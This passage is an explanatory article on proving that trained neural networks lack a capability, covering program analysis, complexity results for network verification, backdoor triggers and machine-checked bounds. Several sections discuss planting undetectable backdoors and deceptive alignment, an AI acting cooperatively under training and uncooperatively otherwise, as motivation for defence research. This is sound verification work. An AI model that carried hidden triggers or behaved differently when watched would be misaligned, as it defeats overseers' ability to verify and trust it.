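# Verifying that a trained neural network lacks a capability or an internal pathway

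## What a claim of absence says, and how ordinary software earns one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by an automatic training process, rather than from instructions written by a person. Verifying that a network lacks a capability means producing evidence that it cannot do a certain thing. For example, the evidence might show that an image classifier never mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or that a language model cannot explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The vocabulary for such claims, and much of the ambition behind them, comes from program analysis, the branch of computer science that works out what software can do without running it.

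Suppose a company deletes part of a language model and announces that the model can no longer help with virology. To support this claim, the company might report that the edited model failed all ten thousand virology questions it was given, or that the deleted part used to be active whenever virology came up. Both results are some evidence, but the model might still answer a question that wasn't tested, or hold the same knowledge in another part of the network. For ordinary software, compilers routinely produce much stronger evidence of absence.

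### How a compiler shows that code never runs

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute. Along the way it builds a control flow graph, in which the nodes are statements and the edges are the possible steps from one statement to the next. A call graph does the same job between functions: for each place where a call happens, it lists the functions that the call may go to. A function is reachable if some chain of these edges leads to it from the program's entry point, by convention a function named `main`. Here is a complete program, which starts at `main`:

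```
1  def double(n): return n + n
2  def countdown(n): return countdown(n - 1) if n > 0 else 0
3  def main():
4      x = int(input())
5      print(double(x))
```

The walk starts at `main`, which calls only `double` apart from built-in functions. `double` calls nothing, so the walk ends without reaching `countdown`, and no run of this program calls `countdown`. This argument does not depend on the value of `x`, so it covers every integer a user could type, including those nobody will ever test.

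`countdown` calls itself, so a compiler that deleted only functions without callers would keep it. LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, has a pass for removing dead global code, `globaldce`, that finds everything known to be alive and deletes the rest, including functions called only by themselves or one another. A related pass, `adce`, treats each individual value as dead until it is shown to be alive. "Dead code" therefore covers both code that never runs and code that runs without affecting the result, and the difference matters a good deal for neural networks.

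All of this depends on knowing the whole program. If the five lines were part of a library, another program could call `countdown`. GraalVM's *Native Image Compatibility Guide*, which documents a tool that compiles Java applications into stand-alone executables, calls this condition a closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, the builder knows all the code when it builds the executable, and the executable loads no new code when it runs. Some language features make this assumption harder to satisfy. GraalVM's *Dynamic Features of Java* gives the example of reflection, which lets a program choose at run time which of its own elements to use. The Python equivalent would be to change line 5 so that the program reads a function's name from the keyboard and calls that function. A user could then type "countdown", and the program would fail if an analysis had deleted the function.

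### Why the analysis has to err on one side

One might hope for an analyser that always gets reachability exactly right. No such analyser can exist for ordinary programming languages. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general result that now carries his name. Take any property of the set of numbers that a program lists, provided that some such sets have the property and some lack it. Then no general method can decide, from the program, whether its set has the property. (Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and a good deal of modern software engineering lives on that remark.)

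The argument for reachability adapts one about constants in *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025). Suppose a program first simulates an arbitrary computation and then calls `countdown`. The call happens if and only if the simulated computation stops. An analyser that could always determine whether the call can happen would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

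Møller and Schwartzbach show that no analyser can decide whether a program can crash, even if it only has to handle programs that always stop. For any program $T$, build a program $S_T$ that takes an input $w$, simulates $T$ on $T$'s own text for at most as many steps as $w$ has symbols, and crashes if and only if $T$ accepts within that time. $S_T$ always stops, and it can crash on some input exactly when $T$ accepts its own text. Suppose an analyser could decide whether such programs can crash. We could use it to build a program $M$ that accepts the text of $T$ exactly when $S_T$ can never crash. When run on its own text, $M$ would then accept exactly when it does not accept, which is a contradiction, so the analyser cannot exist.

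What remains possible is to be wrong in one direction only. Change line 5 of the program to this:

```
5      print((double if x * x >= 0 else countdown)(x))
```

No integer has a negative square, so `countdown` still never runs. But a call-graph analysis that does no arithmetic finds two possible targets and adds an edge to each. The analysis over-approximates, which Møller and Schwartzbach describe as allowing too many edges in a call graph but never too few. The compiler therefore keeps `countdown`, which makes the program a few bytes larger but doesn't break it.

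An analysis is sound if it never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify a true one. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim. The call-graph analysis is sound and incomplete. So is an analyser that always returns "maybe", so soundness alone is worth little. The terms are also used differently in different fields. Møller and Schwartzbach note that people call a testing tool sound when every error it reports is real, even if it misses others. They also note that analysers for real languages often give up some soundness to gain speed and precision, with Java reflection as the standard case. Even for ordinary code, then, the guarantee depends on which of these compromises the toolmaker made.

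Rice's theorem concerns languages in which a program can loop without limit. One pass through a network of fixed size has no such loops, so an exact method exists in principle. The obstacle is the amount of computation it requires.

### What a neural network is made of

The basic unit, called a neuron, takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes on the result. Neurons come in layers, each feeding the next. Between layers the network applies a simple non-linear function, since otherwise the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $j$ in layer $i$ of a ReLU network therefore computes

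$$x_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_{j,k}\, x_{i-1,k} + b_{i,j}\Big).$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps so that the outputs better fit a set of examples, and nobody chooses the individual values.

Language models add a component called attention. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a long list of numbers. An attention layer computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" from each token's list. At each position, it compares the query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and adds up the corresponding values, weighted by those proportions. This moves information from one part of the text to another. Layers of ordinary neurons sit between the attention layers, and at the end the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

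### Where the comparison with code breaks down

Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, writes a small ReLU network out as a program. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The program has six lines that multiply and add, four lines that apply ReLU, and a final comparison that picks the label. The six arithmetic lines use twelve weights and six biases, and all six run on every input. Every part of the program is reachable from the entry point. The same is true of networks with attention, because the proportions that attention computes are never zero in exact arithmetic.

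The only internal branches are the four ReLUs, and one of them, on the first neuron of the second hidden layer, never changes its input. That neuron adds 0.40 times one number to 1.21 times another, with a bias of zero. Both numbers are ReLU outputs, so neither they nor their sum can be negative. This short argument proves that the branch setting the neuron to zero is dead code, but the proof is nearly worthless. A compiler could drop one comparison but no weights, and we would learn nothing from it about what the network cannot do.

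Static analysis does better when it tracks values instead of reachability. Urban gives a second two-input network, which outputs whichever label, A or B, has the higher score. We want to check that B never wins when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The simplest sound method uses the ranges of each neuron's inputs to compute a range for its output, layer by layer. This gives a score between 0 and 10 for A and between −4 and 4 for B. The ranges overlap, so the method returns "maybe". Intervals don't record that both scores depend on the same inputs. A method that keeps each neuron as a formula in the inputs finds that the score for A is $3s + 2$ and the score for B is $s - 1$, where $s$ is the sum of the two inputs. The ranges are then 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, so A always wins and the claim holds for all of the infinitely many input pairs.

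Both methods are sound, but only the one that uses formulas could certify this true claim. Urban then modifies the network so that one ReLU can be either active or inactive, and that method fails too. A more precise method, which keeps an upper and a lower formula for each neuron, certifies the claim again.

So proofs of absence for neural networks do exist. This one was possible because the claim was stated in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs, with two inequalities for the inputs and one for the outputs. In the five-line program, a programmer supplied the terms by putting the counting into a function and naming it `countdown`. The weights of a trained network have no such labels. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) describes networks as "semantically non-compositional", meaning roughly that one cannot work out what the whole does by working out what each part means and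 combining the results. If so, networks lack the parts needed for proof by parts, which is how people verify large programs. Interpretability researchers try to find meaningful parts after training, but superposition (many features sharing the same neurons) is one reason to doubt that they can.

A requirement has to be written as inequalities before a solver can check it, and these may no longer show what the network's inputs mean. Daggitt and colleagues verify a small network that steers a car in a cross-wind. If the current and previous sensor readings both put the car within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road, then the steering output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, must stay within 1.25 of zero. For the solver, half of this requirement becomes a search for $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 such that $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \le 2.75$. This translation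 only takes algebra, because the network has two inputs with a known scale. Nobody has the inequalities for "helps with virology", so the company's claim faces this problem before computing power becomes an issue.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception to the rule that every part of a network runs on every input. In these models, a small component called a router scores a set of alternative blocks, the "experts", for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. An expert can therefore go unused, and an engineer can log when it does. But the scores depend on the input, so an expert that never ran in a million logged prompts might still run on another. Proving that it never runs would require bounding the router's scores over all inputs, which is the same kind of problem as before. Even that proof would not show which capability had gone unused, because the expert's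 weights are unlabelled. The usual training procedure does not assign virology to one expert and French to another, and the knowledge of virology may well be in the layers that every token passes through.

### What the company could be claiming

"The model can no longer do X" may refer to a behaviour, a pathway or a capability, and the five-line program shows that these can differ. A behaviour is a stated relation between inputs and outputs, such as "prints 0 on some input". A pathway is a route through the components by which some feature of the input can influence some output. Deleting `countdown`, which always returns 0, does not stop the program from printing 0, because `double` still prints 0 when the input is 0. Removing a pathway does not remove a behaviour that another pathway can also produce. A behaviour can also be absent without anyone having removed a component. The original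 program, for example, never prints an odd number for any integer input.

A capability is looser than either. It is the ability to succeed at a kind of task under some prompt, some set of tools or some small amount of further training, whether or not it shows by default. Changing `n + n` to `n + 1` in line 1 alters a single character, and the program then prints odd numbers half the time. The earlier proof is still correct, but it applies only to the original code. The equivalent change to a neural network is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that anyone who has the weights can carry out.

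Claims of absence also differ in strength. Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and $B$ for the set of outputs that would count as the unwanted behaviour. The weakest claim is that nobody has observed the behaviour, meaning that $f_\theta(x)$ was outside $B$ for each input $x$ that someone tried. Møller and Schwartzbach cite Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. They illustrate it with a short C program whose many memory errors are all in a branch that runs only when the user passes exactly 42 arguments, so any other test misses them. Another of their examples is a one-line program that reads three integers and prints true if their cubes add up to 42. Whether it could print true was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when a computation of more than a million hours found three integers that work. In 2018, more than sixty years without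 a hit would have been substantial evidence that the program never prints true, but that conclusion would have been wrong.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour is impossible on a stated set of inputs $S$, meaning that $f_\theta(x)$ is outside $B$ for every $x$ in $S$, including inputs nobody has tested. Urban's square is such an $S$. The claim does not cover inputs outside $S$, however close. A language model that samples each token from the probabilities it computes gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so strictly it can produce anything. A claim of impossibility for a language model therefore has to specify a probability threshold, or a fixed rule such as always taking the most likely token.

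The strongest claim is that the behaviour would not return after further training. Formally, $f_{\theta'}(x)$ stays outside $B$ for every $x$ in $S$ and every $\theta'$ that a stated amount of training can reach from $\theta$. The claim has to state the amount because, with enough data and time, a large network can learn virology from scratch, whatever anyone deleted beforehand. In practice, researchers therefore retrain the edited model and check whether the capability comes back faster than it arises in a model that never had it. Each such experiment tests only particular data and training settings, so the evidence is usually just that nobody observed the capability coming back, which is the weakest kind.

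## How hard it is to decide from the weights what a network can never do

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its results on exact methods for verifying that a network lacks a capability or pathway are precise and mostly discouraging. However, these results concern the worst network of each size, which may be very different from a network produced by ordinary training.

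### The decision problem

To apply the theory, we have to write the claim as a yes-or-no question. Let $N$ be a network, $P$ a condition that describes the stated set of inputs, and $Q$ a condition on outputs that describes the unwanted behaviour. Is there an input $x$ such that $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$ both hold? The behaviour is absent exactly when the answer is no. Researchers call this the reachability problem, and they usually require $P$ and $Q$ to be lists of linear inequalities, like the ones that defined Urban's square.

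If the answer to a reachability question is yes, a single input can prove it, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. This puts reachability in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly.

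Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, retell the standard proof, which uses a different certificate: a guess at which ReLUs are on. On any one input, each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once this pattern is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The requirement that each ReLU match the guess can be written as a linear inequality, and so can the conditions in $P$ and $Q$. Checking whether all these inequalities have a common solution is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly.

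The guess is the slow part, since $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ patterns. Urban's first network has four ReLUs and therefore at most 16 patterns, which a laptop could try almost instantly. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many patterns never occur, and with very few inputs almost none do. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) found the exact maximum of networks with one hidden layer, three inputs and 32 ReLUs by using at most 8,436 candidate points per network, although 32 ReLUs have over four billion possible patterns. This shortcut stops working as the number of inputs grows, and even a small image has hundreds.

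Almost certainly, no method can decide reachability quickly for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. P would then equal NP, which few computer scientists believe. Alsmann and colleagues credit Sälzer and Lange with proving in 2021 that reachability is NP-complete, a result Katz and colleagues had claimed in 2017.

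The complementary problem, deciding whether a network never does $Q$ when $P$ holds, is co-NP-complete. The class co-NP contains the problems whose *no* answers have short certificates, and here the certificate is a single input that shows the behaviour exists. Unless NP equals co-NP, some networks lack a behaviour even though no short, quickly checkable proof of its absence exists in any format.

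Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with fixed-precision weights and arithmetic, as on real hardware. Earlier work by Henzinger and colleagues is often read as showing that rounding makes verification much harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty instead to that work's richer language for writing $P$ and $Q$, in which a condition can refer to individual bits.

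### A logical formula as a network

The proof of hardness turns logical formulas into networks. A formula here is a list of clauses, and each clause says that at least one of a few statements is true. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Deciding this is the textbook NP-complete problem. A small example with two clauses is

$$(a \text{ or } b) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b).$$

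Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a recipe for turning any such formula into a ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the variable $a$, with input $z_a$, four ReLUs compute two numbers:

$$t_a = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a - \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a - 1), \qquad f_a = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z_a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_a).$$

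If $z_a = 1$, then $t_a = 1$ and $f_a = 0$. If $z_a = 0$, it is the other way round. Between these values each number slides linearly, and at $z_a = \tfrac12$ both are zero. They are never both positive. Four more ReLUs do the same for $b$. The next layer scores the clauses as $c_1 = \min(1, t_a + t_b)$ and $c_2 = \min(1, f_a + f_b)$, where two ReLUs compute $\min(1, s)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$. The output is $c_1 + c_2$. The whole network has 13 neurons, and it behaves like this:

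| $z_a$ | $z_b$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter because a network accepts fractions and a logical formula doesn't, so we need to show that fractions can't produce a higher score. We round each input to 0 or 1, with one half going to 0. A clause that is false after rounding contributed nothing before rounding, because every term in its sum was already zero. Every other clause contributed at most 1. The output at a fractional input is therefore never higher than at the rounded one.

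The network therefore outputs 2 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the two clauses are instead "$a$" and "not $a$", the output never exceeds 1, because $t_a$ and $f_a$ are never both positive. "This network never outputs 2" is then a true claim of absence, and it is equivalent to "this formula is a contradiction".

For a formula with $m$ clauses, the claim becomes "never outputs $m$", and the network grows only in proportion to the formula. A fast general method for proving absence would therefore quickly detect contradictions in formulas of any size. A formula with many thousands of clauses can express the claim that a 600-digit number has no factor below a given bound. Its network would be tiny by modern standards, but nobody knows a practical way to check such claims.

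### Secrets, triggers and changing weights

Many questions about a network's safety don't fit the form "is there a bad input?". Wurm classifies eight of them by how hard they are to decide, which depends mostly on how "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question.

Non-interference means that changing the secret part of a network's input can never change its output. For example, a bank might want an applicant's religion to have no effect on their credit score. Wurm proves that checking non-interference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it is exactly as hard as checking any other claim of absence. One can check it by giving two copies of the network the same public inputs, allowing their secret inputs to differ, and determining whether their outputs can ever differ.

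The two-clause network shows why there is no easier way. If we subtract 1 from its output and apply one more ReLU, the result is 0 everywhere when the formula is a contradiction, and 0 on some inputs and 1 on others when it is satisfiable. So if every input is secret, the output does not depend on the secrets exactly when the formula is a contradiction.

Wurm adds that exact non-interference is the wrong standard for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail it, typically by a margin far too small to matter. He proposes comparing the full sets of outputs that two populations can produce, but his upper bound for that problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A simpler standard would require, for example, that changing the secret never moves the output by more than 0.01. This is still a statement about every pair of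 inputs, so Wurm's general lemma puts it in co-NP too.

Even for a small system, testing such a claim on sample inputs can give a very different answer from proving it over all inputs. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when an input can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions. Checking a single removal is co-NP-complete when the system is given as a compact logical circuit. One example is a digit classifier that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, eleven blocks are enough to reproduce every decision, so five look removable. Over all $4^{16}$ possible images (about 4.3 billion), fifteen blocks are necessary. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of images that match on the original eleven but get different labels. Checking all possible images was feasible only because the classifier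 is a decision tree. Its leaves divide the inputs into boxes with one label each, so Simas could compare boxes instead of trying every image.

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor is harder. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels that makes an image classifier output "speed limit" whatever else is in the picture. The network has such a backdoor if some single patch makes it give the target label for every image. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$ when each pixel of the patch takes values from a finite list. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would be in NP if computers could answer any NP question in a single step. It is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and theorists generally believe that the levels are all different.

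If they are, no quick procedure can find every such trigger by calling an exact verifier a polynomial number of times. A patch of nine pixels with 256 values each has about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ versions, and searching them all would take a separate co-NP check for each. Wurm's definition also counts a trigger only if it works on every allowed image. A network could therefore pass an exact check and still be dangerous, because a patch that works on 99 per cent of those images doesn't count.

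The proof depends on the finite list of pixel values. In the two-clause network, setting an input to one half makes "$a$" and "not $a$" both count as false, which no actual truth value can do. Search methods that let the patch vary continuously can settle on such values. Wurm suggests this may be why these methods reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted, but he has no experiments to support it. It is not known whether the continuous version of the problem is equally hard.

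If each weight can lie anywhere in a small interval around its stored value, instead of being fixed, the question becomes whether some choice of weights and input produces the bad output. Wurm shows that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists think this class is strictly larger than NP. The result holds even for networks whose neurons apply no non-linear function, although every standard verification question about those networks is in P when the weights are fixed. Linear programming no longer applies because the network can multiply unknown weights together. For example, if a node's value is an unknown weight $p$ and another unknown weight $q$ multiplies it, the network computes $pq$. Narrowing the intervals doesn't help.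 The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional image networks do. The case where the network uses each weight only once is open.

This matters for the claim that a behaviour would not return after further training. If someone could show that a given amount of fine-tuning moves no weight by more than some $\delta$, then a proof that the behaviour is absent from every network within $\delta$ of the original would cover every fine-tuning run of that size, on any data. Wurm showed that, for ReLU networks, checking "safe for all weights in the box and all inputs" is complete for the universal counterpart of the same class, so the strongest kind of claim is also the hardest to check exactly.

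Wurm dates the paper 25 September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. He says that he used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to propose definitions and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof himself. The reductions for non-interference and triggers are short enough to follow by hand.

### Transformers

Language models use attention and read texts of varying length, which changes the problem. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one verdict. They ask whether a given encoder accepts any text at all.

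The question is undecidable for idealised encoders, which take texts of any length and calculate with exact numbers. No algorithm answers it correctly for all of them, just as Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analyser for programs. The proof reduces a tiling puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general to this question. It assumes attention restricted to the highest-scoring positions, and position information rich enough to compute sums. The question remains undecidable with limited precision if the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

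The problem becomes decidable if the length of the text is limited. It is NP-complete if the limit $n$ is written as $n$ tally marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if $n$ is written in binary. NEXPTIME is the analogue of NP in which a certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. The two results differ partly because complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, and a limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only twenty binary digits.

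Fixed-precision arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, even with no limit on length. If the encoder's position information repeats periodically, the problem is in NEXPTIME. If the encoder may use any position information that the arithmetic can represent, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in that class. This is worse than NP-completeness because theorists have proved that no quick general method exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, while the question is still open for NP-complete ones. Sälzer and colleagues note that lower bounds for encoders carry over to transformers that combine an encoder with a decoder. These theorems do not directly cover decoder-only transformers, which most chatbots use.

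A deployed language model has a finite context window and finite precision, so if its rule for choosing each token is fixed, claims about it can in principle be decided by trying every prompt. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, a couple of pages of text. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. Nearly all the prompts are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones would still have hundreds of digits. Any usable proof therefore has to rule out huge families of prompts at once, as a single linear program does for all the inputs that share an activation pattern.

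### Finding the responsible part

Researchers who want to remove a capability often look first for the components that produce it. In interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's components that is thought to carry out one behaviour. If a small circuit alone produced the behaviour, checking it would take much less computation than checking the whole network.

Confirming that a candidate circuit matches the full network on every input, however, requires showing that two networks are equivalent, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Finding a circuit with at most $k$ components means asking whether some subset of that size gives the same output as the full network on every input. This question has the same form as the one about triggers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), cited in *Formal Mechanistic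 Interpretability* (2026), analyses many versions of the search and finds a large share of them intractable.

An older result about inputs follows the same pattern. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a set of input features that fixes the output whatever the other features are. For ReLU networks with true-or-false inputs, checking a proposed sufficient reason is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether one with at most $k$ features exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. For a classifier with no hidden layers, both problems are in P. People can still find useful circuits by trial and error, but no quick method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit on every network, or certify in general that the circuit it found accounts for everything.

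Computing how often a network does something, rather than whether it ever does, isn't easier either if the answer has to be exact. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the inputs on which a ReLU network outputs yes is complete for #P, the counting version of NP. Theorists widely believe #P to be harder than $\Sigma_2^P$. Random sampling gives a good estimate with little computation, but it can't distinguish a very rare behaviour from an absent one.

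### Judging one input at a time

A dishonest trainer may be able to plant hidden behaviour in a network so that no efficient method can distinguish its weights from those of an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is possible for some kinds of training, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender an easier job. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger or show that none exists. The defender sees one particular input and has to say whether it is the trigger. The authors, from the Alignment Research Center, define this job through a game about a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that label inputs 0 or 1, such as all the networks of a given shape:

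1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must disagree with $f$ at the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which case it is.

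The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start from a function with an oddity at the trigger and "plant" the backdoor by removing the oddity, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the normal one.

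With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce every possible combination of labels, and it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost always if the backdoor affects a much smaller fraction of inputs than one over the VC dimension.

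Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because the defender can use more samples to predict what the original function would output. In the winning strategy, the defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the function under suspicion, and uses only those labels to predict the label of the given input. So few samples will probably miss every place where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, in which case the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's output. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance of losing is at most about 1.5 per cent, by the bound in the proof. The condition is severe for large networks, because the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows at least roughly in line with the number of weights.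 With a billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

This strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can produce a nearly correct rule from random labelled examples. The converse is false, since they also construct classes that are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. Small decision trees are a more natural case where defence takes much less computation than learning. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf each input reaches and reject the input if the leaf is too deep, since very few ordinary inputs reach such leaves. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function arrives at its answer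 and doesn't need to run the function on any other input.

They prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss for the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) and that programs can be efficiently obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Under these assumptions, even judging a single input is beyond efficient methods when the class of functions is rich enough to include functions whose workings are hidden.

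The paper is motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. In this analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The paper notes that the analogy breaks down because training does not pick the trigger at random, and because a defence that relearns the function may reproduce the same deception. It therefore encourages work on more mechanistic defences.

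### Whether trained networks are like the worst case

The hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode logical formulas, and nobody trains a network that way. The proofs imply that no fast method works on every network, but the networks people actually use might all be easy to analyze. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on certain contrived problems but is fast on nearly everything in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis. They showed that adding a little random noise to the numbers in any problem makes the expected running time polynomial, because the contrived problems are slow only when their numbers are precisely arranged. Training is also noisy, so one might expect trained networks to be easy to analyze for the same reason.

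Soltanalian proves that noise alone is not enough. In the two-clause network, a satisfiable formula and a contradiction differ by one unit of output. With more clauses the difference can still be one unit, while the noise in thousands of weights adds up and can exceed it. To avoid this problem, Soltanalian starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. In the networks built from these formulas, the difference in output grows in proportion to the number of clauses $m$. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate, so if the noise per weight is small enough, the difference survives at every size.

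The theorem uses networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is under 0.04 per cent for the smallest formulas in the proof. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every such network, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems quickly with a small chance of error, which theorists find almost as implausible as P being equal to NP.

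The reply removes one reason for optimism, but others remain. Underneath the noise, Soltanalian's networks still encode a formula that an adversary chose, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. A trained network may be easy to verify because it has helpful structure, as Simas's decision tree did. A claim may also be easy to verify because it holds by a wide margin, so a crude over-approximation is enough to prove it. The impossibility proof for circuits also does not show that typical trained networks are hard. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, since people already struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks. They add that a developer who has the training data and the full training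 history knows much more than the defender in their game, and that this might be enough to find a trigger.

How much the worst case matters therefore depends on where the network came from. An auditor who receives weights from an untrusted supplier has to consider that the supplier may have chosen a hard case on purpose. A developer who trained the network from scratch on known data has less reason to worry about this, but nobody has proved that ordinary training produces networks that are easy to verify. The practical way to find out is to run exact solvers on trained networks and see how large a network they can handle.

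## Machine-checked proofs that a small network never does something

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a claim that a network never produces a forbidden output. It returns an input that produces that output, reports that no such input exists, or answers "unknown". The problem is co-NP-complete, so any verifier that always reaches the right verdict will almost certainly be slow on some networks. On many trained networks, though, verifiers finish in seconds by combining two techniques.

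### Ranges and splits

Bound propagation pushes guaranteed ranges through the layers, as in Urban's examples. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1. $h_2$ has the same range. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2, which proves that no input can make the output reach 3.

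The claim that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 is true, because $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, and two numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart. But the intervals only give an upper limit of 2, so the answer is "unknown". That limit comes from letting both neurons equal 1 at once, which would require $x_1$ to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$.

Splitting on the first ReLU removes the impossible combination. If that ReLU is on, $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, so the second neuron outputs zero and $y = h_1$, which is at most 1. If it is off, $h_1$ is zero and $y = h_2$, which is also at most 1. Every input falls under one of these two cases, so the claim holds.

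Exact solvers rely on this kind of case analysis. A mixed-integer programming solver gives each ReLU an extra variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. Writing $z$ for $x_1 - x_2$, the constraints for the first neuron are

$$h_1 \ge 0, \qquad h_1 \ge z, \qquad h_1 \le a, \qquad h_1 \le z + 1 - a.$$

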